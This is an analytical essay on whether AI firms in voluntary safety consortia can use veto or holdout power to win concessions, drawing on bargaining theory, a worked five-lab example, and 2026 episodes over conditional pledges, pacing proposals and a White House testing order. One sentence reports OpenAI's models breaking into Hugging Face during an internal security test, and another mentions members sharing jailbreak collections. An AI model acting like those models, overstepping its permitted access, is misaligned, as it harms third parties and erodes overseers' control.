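# Can firms in voluntary safety consortia use their veto to extract concessions?

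## How the power to block can be turned into a concession

A safety consortium is a voluntary arrangement in which competing firms set, share or supervise safety practices together. AI companies increasingly make their safety commitments this way, through industry bodies, codes of practice and public pledges, as firms in older industries such as nuclear power and chemicals did before them. Because nobody can order a firm to take part, a firm whose consent the others need may be able to withhold it until they agree to a weaker rule, an exemption or a later deadline.

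In principle a firm can do this, but the right to vote no is a small part of what it needs. It can win a concession, meaning a change in its favour that it would not have obtained without its power to block or delay, when the other firms cannot get most of what they want without it and it would lose less than they would if the talks collapsed. The size of the concession depends mainly on each side's fallback, which is what it gets if nobody reaches agreement. A firm with no vote can therefore sometimes win a larger concession than a firm with a veto, because it can stay outside the consortium and benefit from the safety that its rivals pay for. Showing that a particular firm used its power this way is harder, since firms also object to safety rules because the rules are bad.

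### Four ways to block

A member has a formal veto if the arrangement's rules let it stop a decision alone, by voting against it or withholding consent. Many industry bodies work by consensus, under which a measure passes only if no member sustains an objection. Whether this rule gives each member a veto depends on what counts as a sustained objection. If the body can record an objection in the minutes and proceed anyway, the objecting member has very little power to block.

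A firm can also refuse to join a pact that needs everyone. Suppose four labs promise to hold back a risky kind of model provided that all their rivals do the same. The fifth lab can stop them by doing nothing. No clause gives it that right, and what it has is a de facto veto: the ability to stop a decision because others will not act, or cannot succeed, without it. (Drafters can weaken this with a minimum participation clause, which brings an agreement into force once a stated number or share of parties has joined.)

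A member can delay a measure without voting against it or missing the meeting. It can ask for another round of comments, reopen a definition, or ask for its lawyers to review the text again. Enough delay will defeat a measure that has a deadline or whose supporters will lose interest. Economists call this kind of contest, in which waiting hurts each side and the prize goes to whoever gives up last, a war of attrition.

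Finally, a firm can ask a court, competition regulator or government to stop the arrangement. The request can carry force because rivals who agree among themselves on how to run their businesses already have reason to worry about competition law. But while a firm can quickly change its vote, it cannot reliably call off an investigation once officials have opened one. Threatening to complain is therefore much more useful for winning a concession than actually complaining.

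Political scientists call actors with this sort of power veto players. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) defines them as the individual or collective actors who have to agree before a policy can change. Some are established by a constitution, like the two chambers of the US Congress, and others emerge from politics, like the parties in a coalition government. Change gets harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart, because there are fewer alternatives that all of them prefer to the status quo. Tsebelis doesn't call this good or bad, since that depends on whether one likes the status quo. The same is true of safety rules, because a firm can use a veto to avoid being bound by a new rule, but a careful firm can also use it to stop rivals from loosening a rule that already exists.

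Tsebelis also distinguishes the power to refuse from the power to propose. Whoever proposes a take-it-or-leave-it text can choose its favorite among the versions that all the veto players would accept. In an industry body, the proposer is often the firm whose staff write the draft.

### Why unanimity protects members and makes agreement expensive

The classic account of how a veto affects a group comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. They imagine a self-interested person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of future votes he or she will be on, and they weigh two costs.

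A veto protects a member from harm caused by other members' decisions. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of an oil pool with many owners. An owner with more modern equipment than the neighbours has good reason to want joint limits on drilling. But if a simple majority sets the quotas, they may well be wrong for that owner, who must accept them without compensation. Only a rule that requires everyone's consent reduces the expected harm to zero. A lab that builds its models differently from its rivals is in much the same position when the rivals draft a joint test.

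The other cost is that of reaching agreement. When a deal would make everyone better off, the gain can be divided in many ways, and each party will try to hide how much it wants the deal in order to get a larger share. If everyone must consent, each consent is worth the entire gain to the group. Buchanan and Tullock explain in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that this bargaining is restrained when there are only two parties, because whoever refuses also loses their own gain and shares the blame for the failure with just one other person. In a larger group, the refuser still loses the gain, but the blame is spread more widely and everyone knows less about what the others will accept. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect members of larger groups to concede less readily.

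Their illustration is a zoning rule from some American towns, under which any 20 per cent of the property owners in an area can block a change of use. One stubborn owner cannot do it alone. Offered some compensation, even that owner will hesitate to refuse, for fear of finding too few allies for a protest. If the rule were 100 per cent consent, the most stubborn could hold out for the entire surplus. The move from 100 to 80 per cent matters far more than the twenty points suggest, because it gives the group substitutes for any one member. (A shopper cannot haggle much with a trader who has other customers, for the same reason.)

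Buchanan and Tullock add that unanimity is more practical for small groups of similar members. There are few leading AI developers, which helps, but they are not very alike because some publish their models' weights and others only sell access.

Miller and Vanberg tested the argument in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* with 48 students at Oxford. Groups of three had to divide £20, which shrank by a tenth after each failed round. Under majority rule, 87 per cent of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70 per cent under unanimity. Some of the gap arises because it is harder to get three people to agree than two. But individuals were also more likely to refuse under unanimity. When a proposal offered them about what they could expect from another round (roughly 30 per cent), 64 per cent refused, against 48 per cent under majority rule. In a later experiment, reported in *Group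 size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), they found that first proposals also fail more often in larger groups.

Rejecting an offer gained people little. Those who had turned down an average of 28 per cent were offered an average of 32 per cent in the next round, though the evidence is thin because Miller and Vanberg could follow only 22 cases. If the 32 per cent is a share of the smaller sum then available, it equals 28.8 per cent of the original sum. The veto did protect people from being left out. In the last ten periods under majority rule, 78 per cent of proposals gave one of the three people nothing, while almost every proposal under unanimity gave each person at least 30 per cent.

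*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), an experiment with language models as the players, reports a starker result in the same direction. Majority rule enacted a change in 15 of 24 cases of conflict, while unanimity did so in 2, and both of those changes made everyone better off. These results are weak evidence about companies.

A veto that every member holds seems to protect members and slow decisions without giving any one of them a larger share. In *Veto power in committees*, Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) found that committees with a single veto player also took longer to decide, but the veto player received a larger share and was much less willing to compromise than the other members. In a consortium that runs on consensus, every firm has the same formal veto. If one firm can still extract concessions for its consent, its advantage must come from something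 else, and the obvious candidate is what happens to each firm when the talks fail.

### A worked example with five labs

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) built the fallback into the theory of bargaining. He asked what division two rational people would settle on if they were equally skilled at bargaining and each knew exactly what the other wanted. He required that no other available bargain be better for both, that people in symmetrical positions get equal amounts, and that removing options they would not have chosen leave the answer unchanged. The only division that meets these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two gains, with each gain measured from the fallback. When the parties can pay each other in money, this means they split the total gain over their fallbacks equally.

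Nash's proof covers two parties. The example here extends the rule to five, as economists commonly do, and assumes that each party bargains for itself.

Five hypothetical labs, A to E, are considering a joint testing rule. Each would get a benefit of 10 from it through fewer accidents and more public trust. The rule would cost A, B, C and D 4 each, leaving each of them a net gain of 6. It would cost E 9, perhaps because E's product is harder to test, leaving E a net gain of only 1. The five labs' combined net gain would be 4 × 6 + 1 = 25.

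Write $d_E$ for E's fallback and $D$ for the sum of all five fallbacks. Each lab ends up with its fallback plus a fifth of whatever cooperation adds. E already gets 1 from the rule itself, so the payment it can extract from the others is

$$T = d_E + \frac{25 - D}{5} - 1.$$

Suppose first that E can stop everything, which would leave all five with 0. The gain to divide is then the full 25, or 5 each. The rule gives E 1 and the others 6 each, so each of the other four pays E 1, and all five end up with 5.

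If E has no veto, the other four can go ahead without it. Because E's models stay untested, each of the four gets a benefit of only 8, which leaves 4 after costs of 4. Much of what they produce, such as public trust in AI, also reaches E, so E free rides: it gets the 8 and bears none of the costs. The fallbacks now add up to 4 × 4 + 8 = 24, and bringing E in would add just 1, to be split five ways. E must therefore end up with 8.2, and since the rule gives it 1, the others have to pay it 7.2.

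Suppose instead that the four can go ahead and exclude E from the benefit, so E gets 0. The fallbacks sum to 16, cooperation adds 9, and each lab's share of that gain is 1.8. E's payment falls to 0.8.

| If E refuses | Fallback of A, B, C, D (each) | Fallback of E | Gain left to divide | E ends with | Payment to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stops | 0 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| The four proceed, E free-rides | 4 | 8 | 1 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
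| The four proceed, E gets nothing | 4 | 0 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Abolishing the veto raised E's price from 4 to 7.2. The other labs' improved fallback lowered the payment by 3.2, but E's free ride raised it by 6.4. With these numbers, E breaks even when its free ride is worth 4, half of the benefit of 8. Losing the veto weakens E's position if the free ride is worth less than that and strengthens it if the free ride is worth more. So removing a veto does not make a holdout (a firm that withholds agreement, from principle or to get better terms) cheaper to bring in if it can free-ride on enough of the benefit. An excludable benefit does lower the price. This is something valuable that only members in good standing receive, such as insurance or certification.

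The abolition does give A, B, C and D a rule whether or not E signs. They may sensibly decide to leave E out, since recruiting it adds only 1 to the total and a few months of legal work would cancel out that gain. Leaving E out is fine if partial coverage is good enough, but less so if E is the lab most likely to cause the accident.

The exact ranking depends on who negotiates with whom. If the other four negotiate as a single party and split the gain equally with E, they pay E 11.5 when it has a veto, 7.5 when it can free-ride and 3.5 when it can be excluded, so the veto is worth more to E than the free ride. Under either way of bargaining, E will not join for less than 7 when it can free-ride, because it would give up 8 to get 1, and the others pay least when they can exclude E.

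### When a threat to block is credible

The arithmetic depends on everyone believing that E will refuse. Whether they should believe it depends first on who would be hurt by a refusal. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) is about AI workers, but its definition of bargaining power, borrowed from the study of labour disputes, fits firms equally well. It defines bargaining power as the ability to harm the other side by failing to agree, and to avoid or absorb the harm to oneself.

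If everything stops when E walks out, E loses 1 and the other four lose 24 between them. This difference may not win E a concession, because E would still rather sign without one than lose the rule. If the others know this, they can refuse and wait for E to sign. If E can free-ride, however, it is better off outside than inside, so its threat to leave is credible.

E can also profit by exaggerating its costs, because real firms lack the full knowledge of each other's preferences that Nash assumes. Suppose the test really costs every lab 4, including E. Each of the five labs then gains 6, and no payments are due. If E persuades the others that its cost is 9, they will pay it 4 in total, leaving E with a gain of 10 and each of them with 5. Outsiders can't easily check claims about the burden of a safety rule, so a firm that intends to sell its consent will overstate that burden.

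A veto player also gains from being able to wait, especially when it loses little by waiting. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, cites a 1996 result by Winter in which the share going to members without a veto falls to zero as the loss from delay becomes negligible. In a safety consortium, the advantage depends on who has a deadline. A member that has promised nothing can hold out against a group that has publicly promised a standard by a certain date, but a firm that needs the consortium's approval before it can sell a product is poorly placed to wait.

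The last condition is that the others will not punish the firm later. Firms in a consortium negotiate repeatedly, on this rule and the next one, and often on other business. A member that extracts a concession today may find no support for its own proposals next year, or may lose its place on the committee that writes the drafts. If it threatens to walk out and then doesn't, nobody will believe it the next time. The other firms also have to consider their reputation, because once they have made a concession to E, lab D has a strong incentive to claim that its costs are also very high. Customers, regulators and employees may also hold it against a company that it blocked a safety rule. All this should make a threat to block less credible among firms that expect to deal with each other for years than it would be in a single negotiation.

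Nunnari's own model gives the opposite result. Three members divide a fixed sum in every period, and one of them has a permanent veto. If a proposal fails, the previous period's division stays in force. Nunnari shows that there is always an equilibrium in which the veto player's share gradually rises to nearly the whole sum, however patient the members are and whatever the initial division. This happens because each gain becomes the new status quo, and the veto player can block any attempt to reverse it. The laboratory experiments in the same paper broadly support this result, with the veto player's share growing over time.

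In that equilibrium, though, members look only at the current division and ignore how it came about, so nobody punishes past greed. Nor can the others expel the veto player or start again without it. Both accounts can therefore be right, but about different bodies. Repeated dealing restrains a firm if the other members can retaliate for past demands or leave, but helps it if its veto is permanent and every concession stays in the text until the firm agrees to remove it. A written standard that members can amend only by consensus looks uncomfortably like the second case.

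### Payment in kind

Rival companies rarely give each other cash for a vote, and such a payment would draw the attention of a competition authority. They offer other concessions instead. An Econlib essay on *The Calculus of Consent* gives lower taxes and special benefits as examples of what a voter can hold out for when a group needs near-unanimity. In a safety consortium, the equivalents would be a weaker text for everyone, an exemption for one firm's product, a later start date, or a seat on the board.

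Nash worked through a case in which Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. In the best bargain, Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Without cash to even them out, the gains need not be equal. The useful trades are in goods that the giver values little and the receiver values highly, such as the pen, which is worth 1 to Jack and 10 to Bill.

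A concession in a safety rule can also have this character, except that the harm may fall on people outside the consortium. In the five-lab example where E can stop everything and its price is 4, the others could exempt E from the hardest part of the test instead of paying it. If this cuts E's cost from 9 to 4 and the weaker test lowers every lab's benefit from 10 to 9, each of the five ends up with 9 − 4 = 5, the same as under the cash payment. The labs then have no reason to prefer either deal, but the public has reason to prefer the cash payment because E's product still goes through the full test.

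A board seat gives a firm influence over later drafts, and so some of the proposing power that Tsebelis describes. The firm may not benefit until years after the vote it gave in exchange for the seat, so the concession is easy to miss.

### Telling extraction from objection

With real firms nobody can observe the fallbacks or the true costs. What one can do is put the same four questions to each case:

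1. Could the firm block or seriously delay the measure?
2. Did it ask for something?
3. Did it get it?
4. Would it have got it anyway?

Meeting minutes, successive drafts and public statements will often establish the first three, but the fourth is harder to show. A rule may be weakened after a firm complains for reasons other than the firm's power to block it. Most members may have wanted the change, the drafters may have found the firm's argument persuasive, or a government may already have pressured them. The best evidence is a comparison. For example, another firm without the power to block may have made the same request and been refused, or a draft may have stayed the same through months of argument and changed only when the firm threatened to leave.

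The second question can mislead in the opposite direction. Drafters who know what a powerful member will accept may write it in from the start, so the firm never has to ask. Tsebelis argues more generally that whoever sets the agenda has to propose something the veto players will accept. A test based on demands therefore probably undercounts concessions.

Firms can also have good reasons to block a rule. Buchanan and Tullock saw the veto as a way for members to stop the others from imposing a harmful rule on them. The rule may measure the wrong thing, leak security details, suit only the firms that wrote it, or come too early. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) sets out a theory of Eraslan and Merlo's in which the gains from a deal may grow if the parties wait. In that theory, unanimity leads to efficient results because every member can hold out for the larger gain, while a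 majority may settle too soon, a mistake the paper calls "unjustified agreement". A lab that blocks a testing standard because the tests do not yet work could be keeping its rivals from making that mistake.

What the firm would accept in return for its consent is usually the best clue to whether its objection is genuine. The objection is genuine if the firm would sign once the defect was repaired for everyone. If it would instead settle for an exemption that leaves the defect in place for the others, or for a favour on an unrelated matter, it is using its veto to extract a concession. Many cases will be mixed, because a repair that improves the rule can also save the firm money.

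A lab with a sound objection can also use its veto to get more than compensation for its loss. Suppose the test costs lab E 12 instead of 9, so that the rule would leave it 2 worse off. E is then right to refuse, and the others would have to pay it 2 for it to break even. But if E's refusal blocks the rule for everyone, an equal division of the gain gives E a payment of 6.4. Of that, 2 compensates E for its loss, and E gets the other 4.4 because it can block the rule.

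## The Frontier Model Forum and the labs' conditional safety pledges

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that four leading American AI developers founded in 2023 to work on safety together, makes few decisions that a member would want to veto. A company has more power over its rivals through the rivals' own safety policies, because some of these let a developer relax its safeguards, or carry on at full speed, if other developers do the same. In September 2026 the heads of several labs publicly discussed slowing down together. Most agreed and one didn't, and there is no public sign that any of them asked for something in return.

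### Who runs the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. According to its *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which the Forum defines as models that outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least a year. It must have publicly acknowledged that such models pose serious risks, published guidelines for dealing with those risks, and set up safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside safety research and promise to take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

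Membership dues are small for companies of this size. The Forum's tax filing for the year to June 2024, republished by the website Siviq, shows $2 million in dues. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $3 million for the following year. The Forum had four members for most of the first year and six in the second, so both totals are consistent with a fee of $500,000 each, although neither document lists individual payments. If that is the fee, a member that stopped paying would reduce the Forum's income by a sixth, which the other five could easily replace. The three-year promise also makes it awkward for a new member to join and then threaten to leave.

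Executive director Chris Meserole leads the Forum, and an operating board of company representatives oversees it. The annual report lists six board members, one from each company, most of them senior policy staff. According to the tax filing, the Forum has one class of voting members, and each member appoints one director. The Forum also reported in the filing that no governance decisions are reserved to the members or need their approval. A company therefore seems to exercise its formal power through its single director.

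The Forum has not made public how many votes its board needs to pass a measure. Its tax filing, annual report and website all omit it. The Forum is a Delaware corporation, and state law by default requires a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting, though a corporation's bylaws can require more. Under that default, with all six company directors present and voting, four could pass a measure and three could block it, so no company would have a formal veto. If the bylaws require unanimity, every company has a veto, so having one gives no company an advantage over the other five.

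### Why there is little to veto

The voting rule would matter more if the board made more decisions. Most of the Forum's output is issue briefs, on subjects such as how to classify biosafety tests, and technical reports on how to assess a model's capabilities or use outside assessors. Members can ignore a brief they dislike.

The Forum's output closest to a joint standard is a May 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds, the points at which a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum presented it as an emerging industry consensus. A member could have made that claim hard to defend by objecting, and might have used the objection to get vaguer wording. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened without seeing the drafts.

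The Forum also helps to pay for research. Its founding members and several philanthropic donors set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported a 322-question test of whether a model can help with practical problems in virology. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 the Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum then took over the fund. This may give members more influence over the grants, but a company would gain little by blocking one.

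Information sharing gives members something more valuable. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and improved safety protocols. A firm that withholds information makes the exchange less useful but does not stop the others from sharing. If it stays outside, it may miss warnings about attacks on its own models. Access to the exchange is therefore an excludable benefit, like the one that lowered lab E's price in the five-lab example. The Forum now plans to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers. That should make models safer, but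 it also reduces what a firm loses by staying out.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leave even less room for a veto. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Each company sets its own thresholds, so Meta does not need OpenAI's consent to choose its thresholds and cannot stop OpenAI from choosing stricter ones.

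No public document shows that anyone proposed binding decisions for the Forum and was refused, so the companies may have chosen these forms for reasons other than an unwillingness to accept joint decisions. In the Forum's founding announcement, they described "one vehicle for cross-organizational discussions and actions" and planned a charter and an executive board, which would have been compatible with joint rules. They may have feared antitrust scrutiny, which Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* may deter labs from cooperating even where the benefits are clear. Or perhaps nobody in 2023 knew enough to write a good common threshold. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies have since planned a separate standards body, which suggests that at least three of the six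 are willing to go further than the Forum does.

### How one refusal releases the others

A lab can also make a safety promise alone. Anthropic did so in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Rivals can't veto a promise like this, but they regain some power over it if it depends on what they do.

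OpenAI wrote such a condition into the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It applies if another developer creates or releases a system with High or Critical capability (the framework's two levels of dangerous capability) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of risk, but it must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

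Google DeepMind's condition is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not set out a procedure like OpenAI's for deciding when other developers' inaction would justify not adopting the protections, or a minimum it would keep to in that case.

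In February 2026 Anthropic made the pause itself conditional on competitors. It dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, which remained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors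 are blazing ahead".

How much changed is disputed. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that moving from an unconditional to a conditional policy is a massive change. The commenter seems right as far as bargaining is concerned. Under the old text, a rival's behaviour could give Anthropic a reason to amend its policy, but Anthropic had to do so publicly and take the criticism. Now that the policy contains the condition, Anthropic can respond to a rival's behaviour by dropping a commitment without amending the text.

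These conditions can also set one another off. Suppose that five labs with similar models have each made a conditional promise of some kind, except for lab E, which has promised nothing:

1. E releases a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks, without the safeguards that the others use.
2. A has a clause like OpenAI's. It confirms what E has done and lowers its own safeguards to a little above E's.
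3. B follows a framework only as long as other developers do something similar. With two of its four rivals now offering less protection, it relaxes too.
4. C would pause if it had a clear lead. Its rivals are spending less time on safeguards and catching up, so it carries on.
5. D had offered to slow down if every other lab did the same. It drops the offer.

E has a de facto veto even though it never had a vote and nobody has broken a promise. The chain is not automatic, since the clauses permit labs to relax their standards but don't require them to. A's clause also stops A from going as low as E, whereas B has no such limit.

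D's promise is the most fragile because a single refusal defeats it. In a similar statement quoted by Lawfare, a market-leading developer said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others "at or near the frontier" verifiably did so too. Under that wording, only firms with sufficiently advanced models have a veto, so a company can gain the power to block a slowdown by racing to the frontier.

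Conditional pledges give E a veto, but they may not help it extract concessions. In the five-lab example, E moves from the case where it free-rides to the case where its refusal stops everything. It may be able to demand more or less than before, depending on how the other four bargain. But its threat to refuse becomes less believable, because it could no longer free-ride by refusing and so has a good reason to consent.

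All this assumes that the other labs are sincere. A company that expects a rival to refuse can offer a conditional pause and get credit for it without having to stop.

### The exchange over pacing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal security test. That month more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which is also the reasoning behind the conditional pledges.

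Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did senior researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The signatories wanted different things. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

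A lab can evidently pause on its own after a sufficiently alarming incident, but it may not be able to stay slow while others catch up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face incident had forced his company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That pause suggests that experts cited by Fortune (2026) put the point a little too strongly when they agreed that no single company could credibly slow down on its own without losing ground to less cautious rivals.

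*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, regardless of what its rivals did. The other two steps depend on other companies or on governments, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would face legal obstacles and need government support.

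*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the replies, which came within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know it was a bid for regulatory capture.

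Only Altman added a specific promise. He said OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators, and that it did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Musk made no specific commitment for SpaceXAI. After a day of agreement, two companies had promised to admit evaluators, but none had promised to slow down even if the others refused.

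Mark Zuckerberg of Meta openly opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), which also reported that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. He said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each lab can pace itself without a joint agreement.

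The delay is evidence that a lab can hold back one product without waiting for its rivals. It does not show that a careful lab could do so repeatedly without falling behind. Zuckerberg's resistance did not extend to outside checks, since he signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes as including independent external auditors.

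In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. He added that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. A law would remove the de facto veto that conditional pledges create among the companies it covers, because a firm could no longer release its rivals from their pledges by refusing. It would not bind developers in China. In his September essay, Amodei had warned that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. A Chinese lab can therefore limit how far American firms will slow down even if it takes no part in their talks, and the American firms have no obvious way to win its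 consent with concessions.

Even the unilateral promise has proved hard to keep in full. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs are not giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect intellectual property. If he is right, the labs weakened the promise without any rival demanding it.

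### Did anyone ask for a concession?

The first of the four questions is whether a firm could have blocked the measure. OpenAI and Google could probably have blocked a joint slowdown by carrying on as before. Meta's position is less certain, because it depends on whether the other labs consider its models close enough to the frontier to worry about. None of them could have blocked Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators.

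None of the reported replies from Altman, Musk, Hassabis or Zuckerberg includes a demand. An antitrust exemption was an obvious thing to ask for, but Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for one. Zuckerberg objected to coordination itself, and did not offer to join in return for a later date or an exemption for Meta. He may still have had a commercial motive for staying out, since a company that keeps its pace while its rivals slow down can gain on them, but that would not amount to demanding a concession.

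Amodei came closest to making a demand when he asked the government to let the labs coordinate despite antitrust restrictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. But Amodei made his request to the government, not to his rivals. The waiver would have covered them too, and he had committed Anthropic to evaluators without waiting for it. In passages of the November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he also argues against two favours that a company might be expected to want in exchange for supporting regulation. He says that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than a federal one, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability.

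Because no demand is on record, the other two questions cannot be answered here. The companies may have bargained in private, which public statements would not show. They may also have had nothing to bargain over yet, since a firm cannot seek a weaker rule or a later deadline until a draft proposes a rule and a date. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was not yet clear whether the labs even agreed on what "slow" meant.

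## The dispute over a US standards body for frontier AI in 2026

In May 2026 AI companies had a draft to bargain over, a White House order on testing new models before release. One clause set a 90-day period, which companies could try to shorten. President Trump called off the signing, and twelve days later he signed a version with a 30-day period. Later in the year Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly lobbied him against a federally overseen standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted, and the plan stalled. Both outcomes favored the objectors, but it is harder to establish that their power to block was the reason, and there is no public sign that any of them traded its consent for something else.

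### The order that Trump called off

The May document was a draft executive order directing federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government early access to their most capable models. According to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, officials were responding to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit security flaws by itself. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the White House shared a draft with company representatives late on Tuesday 19 May. Trump planned to sign the order that Thursday, and some executives were already on their way to Washington when he cancelled the signing.

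Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the executive order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites reports that suggest a less flattering explanation, that the leading chief executives could not attend the ceremony and were going to send more junior people.

Most accounts point to lobbying as the reason Trump changed his mind. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, seemed willing to accept the order when officials briefed him on it. But late on Wednesday he began warning that a voluntary review could become mandatory in practice, and on Thursday morning he phoned Trump without telling the White House staff. The Washington Post reported that calls from Musk and Zuckerberg also helped change Trump's mind. Semafor, citing people familiar with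 the matter, named the same three men and added that Musk and others had found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

Musk and Meta deny this. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk called the Post's claim false and said that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta said that Zuckerberg, too, had spoken to Trump only afterwards. Musk's denial is broader than Meta's, because if he did not know what the order said, he can hardly have campaigned against its contents. Meta's statement covers only the timing of one conversation and could be true even if Meta's lobbyists had spent the week talking to Trump's staff. Sacks's intervention is the best documented of the three, but he was not running an AI company.

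Some companies wanted a smaller change, cutting the 90-day window to 14 days, according to The Information and other outlets. Neither Gulf News nor The Decoder names these companies, so their reports don't show whether the men who reportedly phoned Trump were connected to them. Semafor's source said OpenAI supported the order.

### What changed before Trump signed

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. Gizmodo had published the full draft, so readers can compare it with the final text.

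| Clause | Leaked May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (section 1) | Promote AI innovation and security without burdensome regulation | The same aim, in largely the same words |
| Government cyber defence (section 2) | Tasks for agencies, including a clearinghouse for software flaws that the Treasury sets up | The same |
| Who designs the testing scheme (section 3) | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, consulting the head of the standards institute NIST, among others | The same, except that they consult the Commerce Secretary, through the head of NIST |
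| Which models it covers (3a) | The NSA's director decides, using classified tests of cyber capability | The same |
| Early access for the government (3b) | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Ban on licensing (3c) | Nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance | The same |
| Criminal use of AI (section 4) | Prosecutors give it priority | The same |

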